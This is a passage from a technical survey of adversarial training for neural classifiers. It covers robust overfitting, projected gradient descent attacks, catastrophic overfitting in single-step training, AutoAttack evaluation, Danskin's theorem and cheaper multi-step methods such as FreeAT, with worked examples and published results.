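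The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the weights from the point where robust error on held-out data was lowest. With early stopping, plain PGD training reached a robust error of 43.2%, slightly better than the 43.4% reported for TRADES, a later method that balances clean and robust error and had seemed a large advance on PGD training. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its robust error rose to 50.6%. The best figures are slightly optimistic, because the team used the test set to choose when to stop. Weight penalties and most kinds of data augmentation did no better than early stopping. Adding unlabelled images sometimes did better, but the results were erratic.

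Researchers disagree about the cause of robust overfitting. *Does Order Matter* (2026) connects it with the amount of data, citing results that robust learning can need far more labelled examples than ordinary learning, even in simple settings. The size of the perturbation budget also matters. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 was mild at ε = 2/255 and more severe at larger values.

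*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) follows individual test images from the point of greatest robustness to the end of training. Some images the network had learnt to classify robustly became vulnerable again, although it still classified the clean versions correctly. The paper attributes this to the network memorising noise in the training images, which moves the boundary between classes closer to these test images.

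*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) instead attributes robust overfitting to the min-max objective itself, in which the adversary maximises a surrogate for the classification error. The paper proposes an objective in which the adversary maximises the margin by which a wrong class outscores the right one, and this removed robust overfitting in its experiments. If that result holds more widely, a shortage of data cannot fully explain the problem.

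Language models overfit in this way too, as Miyato and colleagues saw with their LSTM. In *Exploring Robust Overfitting for Pre-trained Language Models*, Zhu and Rao (2023) found that the loss on attacked test texts rises as fine-tuning continues, and attributed this to the model memorising adversarial training examples. Flooding, which stops the training loss from falling below a chosen level, reduced this overfitting for three adversarial training methods.

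Anyone applying the inequality should therefore calculate ρ on held-out examples. Even then, the result applies only to inputs from the same source, so we can infer little about product reviews from a limit calculated on film reviews.

### The right allowed set

Robust risk measures a model's loss only under perturbations in the allowed set. Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network with ε = 0.3, and its accuracy under attack dropped sharply at slightly larger ε. The L∞ ball also leaves out changes that people would barely notice, such as a small shift of the whole image, and the team called for better measures of visual similarity.

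Enlarging S does not solve this, because the objective assumes that the correct label stays the same throughout the set. Some of the MNIST digits that Mądry and colleagues perturbed by an L2 norm of 4 would also fool people. Training on such examples with the original label teaches the network to misclassify them. In text, an attacker substitutes words or characters, and a ball around the embeddings may exclude harmless synonyms but include words that reverse the meaning.

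## Finding the worst perturbation: projected gradient descent

The inner maximisation is NP-hard (Tsiligkaridis and Roberts, 2020, *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training*), so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Mądry and colleagues therefore approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). Its steps go uphill on the loss, which is the same as descending on its negative.

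### The algorithm

For an input x with the correct label y, PGD takes K steps of size α:

```
δ = random point in the allowed set
repeat K times:
    g = gradient of loss(x + δ, y) with respect to δ

    L∞ version:  δ = δ + α · sign(g)
                 clip every entry of δ to between −ε and ε

    L2 version:  δ = δ + α · g / ‖g‖₂
                 if ‖δ‖₂ > ε, multiply δ by ε / ‖δ‖₂
```

Each step is a small FGSM or FGM step, but PGD computes the gradient at the current point rather than the original input. If the step leaves the allowed set, the projection moves δ to the nearest point inside it. Suppose ε = 1 and a step takes δ to (0.9, 1.2), whose L2 length is 1.5. The L2 version divides δ by 1.5 to get (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 and the same direction. The L∞ version only reduces the second entry to 1, giving (0.9, 1). For images, PGD also keeps every pixel within its valid range,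 but embeddings have no such range.

Recomputing the gradient matters when one part of the perturbation changes the effect of another. Suppose a perturbation (a, b) raises the loss by a + 3ab, under an L2 budget of 1. At the original input the gradient is (1, 0), so b seems to have no effect. FGM moves to (1, 0) and raises the loss by 1. PGD with α = 0.5, starting from the original input, does better:

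| Step | Gradient before the step | δ after projection | Rise in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0.50, 0) | 0.50 |
| 2 | (1, 1.50) | (0.78, 0.42) | 1.75 |
| 3 | (2.25, 2.33) | (0.82, 0.57) | 2.23 |

The highest possible rise is 2.24, so three steps almost reach it. But if PGD starts at (−0.5, −0.6), it ends near (−0.61, −0.80), a local maximum where the rise is only 0.84 and every small move within the budget lowers it. An attacker can guard against poor local maxima by running PGD from several random starts and keeping the best result.

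Mądry and colleagues used the L∞ version, with 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST (ε = 0.3) and 7 steps of 2 on CIFAR-10 (ε = 8). In both cases the steps add up to more than ε, so PGD can reach the edge of the ball from its centre. They used a single random start for each image during training, because each pass through the data uses a new one. They then updated the weights using the gradient at the perturbation PGD found, which they justified with Danskin's theorem. With 7 attack steps, each update takes 8 forward and backward passes instead of 1.

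### Many maxima with similar losses

PGD would be unreliable if the local maxima of real networks differed as much as 2.24 and 0.84 do. To check whether they did, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

From every starting point, the loss rose quickly and then levelled off. The final losses for each image were close together, with no outliers, and were much lower on the adversarially trained networks. But the maxima were about as far apart as two random points in the ball. For MNIST, that distance is roughly 6.9 if we ignore the limits on pixel values, compared with 8.4 from the centre of the ball to a corner. Along the line from one maximum to another, the loss dipped but stayed well above its value at a random point.

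Some of the perturbations had a negative dot product with the gradient at the original image. FGSM and FGM cannot find these, because their steps always have a positive dot product with that gradient.

### The first-order conjecture

From these results, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input will not find much higher maxima than PGD does. If so, a network that resists PGD would resist all such "first-order" attacks. They compare this with cryptography, where a system counts as secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can break it, even though a break may exist.

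Madry et al. concede that their experiments do not rule out isolated maxima with a much higher loss, but argue that first-order methods would struggle to find them, since 100,000 restarts turned up none. That result only makes it unlikely that PGD reaches such a maximum from more than about 0.003% of starting points. In 784 dimensions, a cube half as wide as the ball fills about 10⁻²³⁶ of the ball's volume, so random starts would almost certainly miss it. Resistance to PGD is therefore evidence that a network is robust, but does not prove it.

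Proofs about PGD cover only much simpler networks. In *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* (2023), Mianjy and Arora gave what they believe is the first convergence guarantee for the attack. It applies to two-layer networks with two classes, and only when some allowed perturbation makes the network misclassify the input by a clear margin. They also had to change the loss that the attack maximises. For a margin z, which is positive when the network classifies the input correctly, they replaced log(1 + e^(−z)) with −log(1 + e^z). Both losses rise as z falls, so the same perturbation maximises both, but the new loss avoids the near-zero gradient that the ordinary loss has when the network is confidently correct.

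### Results and network size

The table shows the accuracy of the networks that Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD in 2017.

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | – | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | – | 45.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% | – |

No earlier network had withstood such a broad set of attacks at these levels. The accuracy of an ordinarily trained MNIST network fell from 99.2% on clean images to 6.4% under FGSM alone. But the MNIST column also shows the limits of the loss-surface study. Although the local maxima have similar losses, more steps and restarts lowered accuracy by another 3.9 points. When an image is close to the boundary between two classes, a slightly higher loss is enough to change the predicted class.

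Attackers without access to the weights did much worse. When Mądry and colleagues computed the perturbations on a separately trained copy of the CIFAR-10 network, the original network's accuracy under 7-step PGD was 64.2%, compared with 50.0% under a direct attack.

Robust networks need to be larger because the boundary between classes has to avoid a whole ball around each image. A straight line may separate two groups of points and still cut through the squares around them. Madry et al. started with a tiny MNIST network, with 2 and 4 filters in its two convolutional layers, and kept doubling its size. The network in the table has 32 and 64 filters. The smallest networks learnt nothing useful when trained with PGD. Larger networks also withstood single-step attacks somewhat better after ordinary training.

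### Why training on a single step fails

When ε is small, the loss is often nearly linear within the ball, so FGSM's perturbation is close to PGD's and training on it works. With a larger ε, the network can lower its training loss without becoming robust, as the wide CIFAR-10 network trained on FGSM examples did. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) points out that the single-step objective has two very different solutions. Either no nearby input causes a high loss, or such inputs exist and the single step misses them. In its experiments, single-step training weakened the attack itself, so even undefended networks easily classified the FGSM examples made for the trained networks.

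The perturbation can also reveal the correct label, because FGSM uses that label to compute it. Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking. One of their ImageNet networks, trained on FGSM examples, classified 76.6% of clean images correctly but between 86.2% and 88.7% of FGSM images. They think the network learnt to recognise the simple pattern that FGSM adds. They therefore advise against using FGSM to measure robustness, and prefer single-step attacks that do not use the correct label.

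The failure can be sudden. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named it catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free*. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples with ε = 8/255. The network was moderately robust at first, but around the 23rd pass through the data, its test accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. The network withstands FGSM but not the stronger PGD, even on the same images, whereas robust overfitting is a gap between training images and new ones.

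Andriushchenko and Flammarion traced the collapse to the loss function becoming nonlinear around the images. They measured the cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in the ball around it. The cosine is 1 if the loss is linear there, in which case FGSM finds the true maximum, and about 0 if the two gradients are unrelated. It fell sharply at the moment of collapse, so the gradient at the original image was no longer a good guide to the rest of the ball. A single filter in a one-layer network was enough to cause this.

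Tsiligkaridis and Roberts found another sign of the collapse with the Frank-Wolfe attack, which averages the FGSM steps from several points instead of adding and projecting them. If the gradient has the same signs at every point, the average is a corner of the ball, which has the greatest possible L2 length. The steps partly cancel when the signs change, so the average is shorter. The average length fell when the network collapsed, and two attack steps were enough to detect the drop even though they fooled the network only 16% of the time. Their training method therefore adds steps when the perturbations are short and removes steps when they are long.

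### What a random start does

Wong and colleagues made FGSM training work at ε = 8/255 by starting from a random point in the ball, then taking one sign step and clipping the result. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under 50-step PGD with 10 restarts from 0.00% to 44.01%, or to 46.06% with a step of 10/255. Training took about 12 minutes. PGD training with 7 steps and the same speed-ups was more robust, reaching 50.69% in 69 minutes, although Wong and colleagues describe their method as being as effective as PGD training.

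They suggested that random starts help by making the perturbations more varied, since plain FGSM produces only perturbations at the corners of the ball. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing the perturbations from 10-step PGD to the corners as well. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for normal PGD, so variety does not explain why random starts help.

Their own explanation is that a random start makes the perturbation shorter, and the linear approximation is more accurate over a short distance. With a step of 1.25ε, the L2 length is on average about 89% of FGSM's. If the explanation is right, plain FGSM should work just as well with its step cut from 8/255 to 7/255. It did, reaching a robust accuracy of 45.35%, compared with 45.60% for random starts. The explanation also accounts for why Wong and colleagues' robust accuracy fell back to 0.00% with a step of 2ε.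 A step that long takes every entry to ε or −ε from any starting point, so the perturbation is as long as FGSM's.

Random starts therefore only postpone the problem. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), which measured it with AutoAttack, a stronger test described below. The last column shows results for the paper's own single-step method, which replaces the random noise with a step based on another norm.

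| ε | Plain FGSM | FGSM with a random start | Step based on another norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 74.72% | 71.47% | 76.14% |
| 4/255 | 61.58% | 54.85% | 62.12% |
| 8/255 | 0.00% | 35.77% | 42.43% |
| 10/255 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 25.89% |

At small perturbation budgets, where plain FGSM does not collapse, the random start made the network less robust. At ε = 8/255, the network trained with plain FGSM classified 84.89% of clean images correctly, so clean accuracy did not reveal the collapse.

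Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed GradAlign, which adds a penalty when the gradients at an image and at a random nearby point have different directions. This prevented the collapse at larger budgets, but Tsiligkaridis and Roberts note that it makes training much slower because the penalty requires differentiating through a gradient. GradAlign and random-start FGSM are still standard baselines, for example in *SORA* (2026).

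### Stronger attacks

Many defences that seemed to withstand PGD later failed against other attacks. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) identify the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss as weaknesses in the usual form of PGD.

Multiplying the toy network's two weights by 100 changes none of its answers, so the perturbation that fooled it before still does. But "great film" now scores 140 instead of 1.4, and the probability of "negative" is about 10⁻⁶¹. 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero, so the gradient of the loss is zero and PGD does not move when it starts from the original review. This is a form of gradient masking, which can also make text classifiers look more robust than they are. One CIFAR-10 defence had 79.67% accuracy when Croce and Hein attacked it through the cross-entropy loss,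 but only 40.22% under their full set of attacks.

That set, AutoAttack, consists of four attacks with fixed settings:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss starts with a step of 2ε. When progress stalls, it halves the step and continues from the best point found so far.
- A second Auto-PGD attack uses a loss based on differences between class scores, divided by another such difference. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves this loss unchanged.
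- FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer.
- Square Attack tries random changes and uses no gradients.

AutoAttack counts an image as correctly classified only if all four of its attacks fail. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published networks without random components and found a lower accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for 8. Several defences with reported record results were weaker than the PGD-trained network from 2017.

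That network held up well, with accuracy falling from the reported 47.04% to 44.04% on CIFAR-10 and from 89.62% to 88.50% on MNIST. This supports the first-order conjecture for networks trained with PGD, since better gradient attacks found only slightly more errors. On MNIST, however, Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowered accuracy to 88.56% on its own, while the best gradient attack in the set lowered it only to 90.57%. This result doesn't contradict the conjecture, which doesn't cover attacks without gradients, but it shows that gradient methods tend to miss some harmful perturbations.

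### Image robustness in 2026

AutoAttack is now the standard test on *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the leaderboard's 98 CIFAR-10 networks for ε = 8/255 with ordinary ones. The most robust network classifies 75.28% of attacked images and 93.6% of clean images correctly, while the best ordinary network classifies 99.5% of clean images correctly. Part of that gap comes from differences in network design. Compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, robust networks were on average 7.6 points less accurate on clean images.

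*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) set the 75.28% record by modifying an adversarially trained network that had scored 73.71%. Before each activation function, it replaces values close to the average with the average itself, which blocks small variations that an attacker could use. This also makes the gradient zero for those values, so part of the 1.6-point gain may come from weakening AutoAttack's gradient attacks. *RobustBench* invites attacks designed for particular networks, partly to catch such cases.

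PGD training is still the main method. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) write in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* that all competitive networks on the leaderboard rely on adversarial training. Their recipe for CIFAR-10 uses 10 PGD steps of size 2/255, close to the 2017 settings, but adds up to 50 million synthetic images from a diffusion model.

More data and larger networks may not be enough to solve the problem. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained the 73.71% network on 300 million synthetic images, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They also trained many smaller networks and fitted a formula for how robustness grows with network size, data and image quality. The formula predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, and that reaching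 that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, a billion times as many.

In a small test, people did no better on the images AutoAttack had made to fool this network. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that human accuracy under attack is also about 90%, because in roughly a tenth of cases the altered image no longer fits its original label. In one example, people no longer agreed that a picture labelled "horse" showed a horse. So even at ε = 8/255, the allowed set contains some perturbations that change the correct answer.

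## Updating the weights against the perturbation found

Adversarial training with PGD, like Miyato and colleagues' FGM training, holds the perturbation constant while updating the weights. The update therefore does not take into account how the worst perturbation would change with the weights.

### Why the perturbation can stay fixed

Write g(θ, δ) for the loss on one example with weights θ and perturbation δ, and φ(θ) for the highest value of g over the allowed set S. If the worst perturbation, δ\*, moves smoothly as the weights change, the chain rule gives

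gradient of φ = (gradient of g with δ\* held fixed) + (effect of moving δ\*)

The second term is zero. If δ\* lies inside S, the loss is flat there in every direction, since otherwise a small move would raise it. If δ\* lies on the surface of an L2 ball, it can only slide along the surface, and the loss is flat in those directions too.

The toy network confirms this. With a budget of 0.5, the worst score for "great film" under weights w is

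w · (1.0, 0.6) − 0.707 · ‖w‖₂

This formula accounts for how the worst perturbation changes direction with w. At w = (2, −1), the formula's gradient is (0.37, 0.92). The shortcut adds the fixed perturbation (−0.316, 0.158) to each token's embedding and sums the results, which gives the same gradient.

The resulting gradient of the loss is (−0.20, −0.50), compared with (−0.20, −0.12) on the clean review. Training against the perturbation therefore raises the second weight about four times as fast, and raising that weight lowered the toy network's robust risk earlier. The shortcut also saves computation by avoiding the second derivatives needed to differentiate through the steps of an attack.

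### Danskin's theorem

Danskin's theorem, from the 1960s, covers cases in which δ\* does not move smoothly. Mądry and colleagues state it with three assumptions:

- S is compact, which for a set of perturbations means that it is bounded and includes its own edge.
- For every δ in S, g is differentiable with respect to θ.
- The gradient of g with respect to θ, written ∇g, is continuous in θ and δ together.

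Then φ has a rate of change in every direction h:

φ′(θ; h) = max over all δ\* of h · ∇g(θ, δ\*)

Here δ\* ranges over every perturbation that attains the highest loss. If there is only one, φ is differentiable and its gradient is ∇g(θ, δ\*), which is the gradient training uses.

Real networks break these assumptions. ReLU and max-pooling units have kinks where the gradient jumps, though Mądry and colleagues argue that training will almost never land exactly on one. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) uses a generalised theorem that allows kinks but still requires a true maximiser. If the loss is max(0, θδ), with θ = 1 and δ between −1 and 1, the worst perturbation is δ = 1, where the weight gradient is 1. A search that stops at δ = −0.5 gives a gradient of 0, so the weight does not move.

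PGD may find only a local maximum of the loss, so Mądry and colleagues apply the theorem to a smaller set around that maximum, within which it is the highest point. This supports the claim that the update lowers the loss near the adversarial example found, but the loss at a higher maximum elsewhere in S may not fall. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem does not strictly apply to an inexact search, and justifies the method by its good results in practice.

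### The disputed corollary

Mądry and colleagues also concluded, as a corollary of the theorem, that when a perturbation reaching the highest loss has a nonzero weight gradient, a small enough step against that gradient lowers φ.

Their proof sets h equal to the gradient. The maximum in the theorem then includes the product of the gradient with itself, which is positive, so φ rises in that direction. They inferred that φ falls in the opposite direction. But φ′ only describes movement in the direction h, and a function can rise both in that direction and in the opposite one.

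Cevher's (2023) lecture slides, *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*, give a one-dimensional example in which the maximum of θδ over δ between −1 and 1 is |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ attains this maximum. For δ = 1, the gradient of θδ with respect to θ is 1, but a step against that gradient, to θ = −0.1, raises the maximum from 0 to 0.1.

No step could have helped in that example, because |θ| was already at its minimum. The corollary can also fail when improvement is possible. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which the step raises the worst-case loss at any learning rate.

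For example, suppose perturbations A and B tie for the highest loss, with weight gradients of (1, 0) and (−2, 1). The table shows the rate at which each loss changes as the weights start to move.

| Direction of the step | Loss under A | Loss under B | Highest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −(1, 0), against A's gradient | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| −(−2, 1), against B's gradient | +2 | −5 | +2 |
| −(−0.5, 0.5), against their average | +0.5 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
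| −(0.1, 0.3) | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Exact ties may be rare, but near-ties cause almost the same problem. If B's loss starts 0.01 below A's, φ has an ordinary gradient, and a very short step against A lowers φ. Any step size above 0.005 still raises φ, because B's loss rises above A's original loss. Near-ties are common. Cevher's talk *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game* shows that perturbations found from different starting points lie well apart but have similar losses. Mądry and colleagues found the same pattern in their study of local maxima.

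### Combining several perturbations

Latorre and colleagues' corrected method, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), finds several adversarial perturbations for each example and combines their weight gradients. The combination must account for how the gradients conflict, because the plain average fails in the table. When perturbations tie for the highest loss, the steepest descent direction is the opposite of the shortest weighted average of their gradients. Here, the shortest average is 70% of A's gradient plus 30% of B's, which gives (0.1, 0.3).

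The computation needed for attacks grows in proportion to the number of perturbations. A finite set of perturbations may also miss one that matters, so DDi guarantees descent only if it has found the relevant maximisers.

On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that training with DDi was more stable than with PGD and that robustness rose faster early on. They used smooth activation functions and left out batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales a layer's activations using averages over the batch. They acknowledge that PGD training still works better on ReLU networks with batch normalisation, and that current theory cannot explain why. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) found that DDi caused extreme overconfidence in text classifiers.

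The corollary is therefore flawed, but this has not undermined PGD training in practice. Cevher, a co-author of the DDi paper, says in the lecture slides that the lack of guaranteed descent does not seem to matter. Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on attacked training images fall steadily.

One possible reason is that updates against different perturbations combine over time. In the example, a step of 0.07 against A's gradient raises B's loss, so the next attack finds B. A step of 0.03 against B's gradient then leaves both losses 0.01 lower than at the start.

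When the loss is convex in the weights, theory supports this kind of progress. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) uses a convex version of Danskin's theorem, under which the gradient at any single maximiser is a subgradient. Moving against subgradients with suitably shrinking steps leads to the minimum, even if some steps raise the loss. A neural network's loss is generally not convex in its weights, so the theorem makes the good results less surprising but doesn't prove that they will occur.

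### Should the attacker maximise cross-entropy?

Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, criticise the objective itself. The defender wants to reduce the classification error, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Gradient methods cannot use this error because it is flat almost everywhere, so training uses cross-entropy instead. Cross-entropy divided by ln 2 is never below the classification error.

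Minimising such an upper bound makes sense for the defender, because pushing it low enough forces the error down too. It doesn't work the same way for the attacker, since raising an upper bound need not raise the error beneath it. Suppose an attacker can produce either of two predictions, and the first class is correct:

| Class probabilities | Cross-entropy loss | Highest wrong score minus correct score | Answer |
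|---|---|---|---|
| (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) | 0.92 | −0.29 | right |
| (0.45, 0.55, 0) | 0.80 | 0.20 | wrong |

With 1,000 classes, a model that spreads its probability almost evenly but slightly favours the right class has a loss of about 6.9, while a model that gives the right class 0.49 and a wrong one 0.51 has a loss of only 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy therefore chooses the first prediction over the second and fails to fool the model. The gap between the two losses can grow with the number of classes.

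Mianjy and Arora made the same criticism and tested it on a model with three scores, (3, 2, 1), the first of them for the correct answer. A perturbation of length 0.7078 can change the scores to (2.499, 2.5, 1), which makes the model's answer wrong and gives a loss of 0.799. But the perturbation with the highest loss in their allowed set, about 0.807, gives scores near (2.49, 2.47, 1.12), and the model's answer is still correct.

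The conflict disappears when there are only two classes. A higher cross-entropy always means a lower probability for the correct class, so the perturbation with the highest cross-entropy causes a misclassification if any perturbation can. The criticism therefore does not apply to an exact search when classifying film reviews as positive or negative.

### Different objectives for attacker and defender

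Robey and colleagues let the attacker maximise the margin by which a wrong class outscores the right one, while the defender still minimises cross-entropy:

minimise over θ: E[loss(x + δ\*, y)]

where δ\* maximises, over δ in S and wrong classes j: score_j(x + δ) − score_y(x + δ)

If the highest margin is positive, δ\* makes the model misclassify the input. Otherwise, no allowed perturbation makes a wrong class outscore the right one. The game is "non-zero-sum" because the attacker's gain no longer equals the defender's loss.

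The team's attack, BETA (best targeted attack), runs a separate search towards each wrong class and keeps the perturbation with the largest margin. This takes nine searches on CIFAR-10, but a next-token predictor would need one for every token in its vocabulary except the correct one.

Searching only towards the most likely wrong class would take less computation but can fail. In an example from Mianjy and Arora, three classes are scored as twice the input's first number, the first number, and ten times the second number, so the input (1, 0) gets scores of 2, 1 and 0. With a perturbation budget of 0.3, the second class can never score higher than the first. The third class starts with the lowest score, but changing the input to (1, 0.3) raises it to 3, above the first class's 2.

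BETA training also holds the perturbation fixed during the weight update. Danskin's theorem does not justify this, because δ\* maximises the margin, while the defender differentiates the loss. With more than two classes, the shift in δ\* as the weights change can affect the loss to first order, so the update is an approximation even when the search is exact.

Robey and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with ε = 8/255 and tested each against five attacks. The table shows each network's lowest accuracy under any of the five. MART, like TRADES, is an established variant of adversarial training.

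| Training method | Clean accuracy, best checkpoint | Lowest accuracy under attack, best checkpoint | Lowest accuracy under attack, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.7% | 43.6% | 39.5% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.6% | 43.3% | 41.0% |
| MART, 10 steps | 78.8% | 44.8% | 41.1% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.4% | 44.3% | 44.1% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.1% | 45.3% | 45.3% |

BETA training almost eliminated the late drop in robustness. With early stopping, however, it beat PGD with the same number of steps by only 0.7 points, while running nine times as many searches. Robey and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to the attacker's use of cross-entropy, as does *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*. The experiment does not isolate that cause, because BETA also differs from PGD in searching in nine directions and keeping the best result.

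As an attack, BETA came within 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack on nine leading CIFAR-10 networks, using 30 steps and a single start. Attackers had already moved away from plain cross-entropy before BETA. The targeted version of Auto-PGD, an older attack, also compares class scores, and it was at least as strong on all nine networks with the same number of steps.

### How much the criticism changes

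If the search is exact, the earlier bound of ρ / ln 2 on the share of vulnerable inputs still holds when both players use cross-entropy, so Robey and colleagues' claim that this choice removes all guarantees of robustness is too strong. The margin attack gives a tighter bound, because the loss at its perturbation cannot exceed the highest loss in S.

It is less clear whether minimising these bounds as far as possible also minimises the error under attack. Robey and colleagues cite claims that no convex loss guarantees this for linear models, and later work that disputes them.

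Mianjy and Arora's experiments suggest that the choice of loss matters more for testing than for training. On an ordinarily trained network that distinguishes 0s from 1s, an L2 PGD attack produced an error of 0.3% with the usual loss and 25.6% with the "reflected" cross-entropy from their convergence proof for PGD. The reflected loss makes the same perturbations easier to find.

On CIFAR-10, with 16 attack steps and ε = 8/255, training with the reflected loss gave 48.8% robust accuracy, compared with 48.9% for ordinary PGD training. Mianjy and Arora conclude that adversarial training can succeed without a strong attack. Their result does not refute the claim about robust overfitting, because they trained for only 20 passes through the data and targeted only the most likely wrong class.

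### Convergence results

Madry and colleagues have no proof that repeated updates reach a robust network, and the existing proofs cover much simpler settings.

Linear models are the easiest case because a formula gives the worst perturbation. Mianjy and Arora cite proofs that adversarial training finds robust linear classifiers when a gap separates the two classes. They also cite later work that extends this result to data with wrong labels.

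Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, studied neural networks so wide that training barely moves the weights from their random starting values. In this "neural tangent kernel" setting, a network behaves almost like a linear function of its weights. They proved that the training loss under the chosen attack comes close to the lowest possible robust loss, and that this lowest loss is near zero. Because the first result covers only the chosen attack, a weak attack can satisfy it while stronger perturbations still fool the network.

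According to Mianjy and Arora, the necessary width grows exponentially with the number of inputs. *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (2020) reduced this to polynomial growth for ReLU networks. Neither paper analyses how long the attack takes to find a good perturbation.

Mianjy and Arora's own theorem covers the PGD attack and also bounds the error on new data. It applies to two-layer networks of any width with leaky ReLU units, which multiply negative inputs by a small constant instead of setting them to zero. Training updates only the first layer. The theorem assumes that a linear boundary separates the two classes with a margin γ and that the L2 budget ν is smaller than γ.

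The number of weight updates grows roughly as 1/(γ − ν)², so a budget of half the margin needs about four times as many updates as a tiny budget, and a budget of 90% of the margin needs about a hundred times as many. For nonlinear models, only attacks that make the network wrong by a clear margin count in the theorem. PGD may need an unlimited number of steps to find a perturbation that barely changes the network's answer.

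*Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (2025) proved convergence for a class of games in which both players are sufficiently wide neural networks, and for attacks that optimise the inputs of wide networks with fixed random weights. In adversarial training, however, the attacker chooses a new perturbation for each example and the network's weights keep changing. None of these theorems covers fine-tuning a pre-trained transformer with perturbed embeddings.

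## Multi-step training of transformers at lower cost

Searching for a perturbation in several steps is slow because each step needs another pass through the whole network. Yang and colleagues report that PGD training with ten steps takes about two hours per epoch on IMDB's 25,000 training reviews, using the smaller BERT model on one graphics processor. In 2019, the methods FreeAT, YOPO and FreeLB reduced the computation by using gradients that PGD training does not use.

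### Counting the passes

A full pass is one forward pass and one backward pass. For each weight update, ordinary training needs one full pass, FGM needs two, and PGD with K steps needs K + 1.

Each backward pass that computes the embedding gradient can also compute the weight gradients with almost no extra computation, but PGD uses the weight gradients only from the last pass.

| Method | Full passes per batch | Weight updates per batch | Perturbations the weights learn from |
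|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 1 | none |
| FGM | 2 | 1 | the single step (and the clean text) |
| PGD, K steps | K + 1 | 1 | the last |
| FreeAT, m repeats | m | m | all m |
| YOPO, m rounds | m, plus short passes through the first layer | 1 | all m |
| FreeLB, K steps | K | 1 | the random start and the next K − 1 |

### FreeAT and stale gradients

Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, use every pass to update both the weights and the perturbation:

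```
for each batch of images:
    repeat m times:
        run one full pass at x + δ to get both gradients
        update θ with the weight gradient
        δ = δ + ε · sign(input gradient), clipped to between −ε and ε
```

Training makes 1/m as many passes through the data, so the total computation is about the same as in ordinary training. The perturbation carries over from one batch to the next. If it were reset to zero, the first of the m updates on each batch would use clean images.

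On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, FreeAT was about as robust as PGD training and took a seventh of the time.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 |
| FreeAT, m = 8 | 85.96% | 46.82% | 785 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 87.25% | 45.84% | 5,418 |

FreeAT lowers clean accuracy when it repeats a batch many times in a row, and Wong and colleagues point out that it still needed over ten hours for a dataset on which ordinary training can take minutes. Researchers continue to use it for images, for example in *Defense That Attacks* (2025).

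Zhu and colleagues identify another weakness, which they call the stale gradient problem. FreeAT changes the weights and the perturbation at the same time, so each update uses an out-of-date value of the other, and larger steps make the mismatch worse. Suppose the loss is θδ, where θ is a weight and δ is a perturbation between −1 and 1. Training has reached θ = 0.1 and δ = 1, the worst perturbation for that θ. A weight step of size 0.2 moves θ to −0.1, while δ stays at 1 because its gradient, computed at the old θ, points upwards. In the next pass the loss is −0.1, the lowest any perturbation could give, whereas δ = −1 would give 0.1.

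### YOPO

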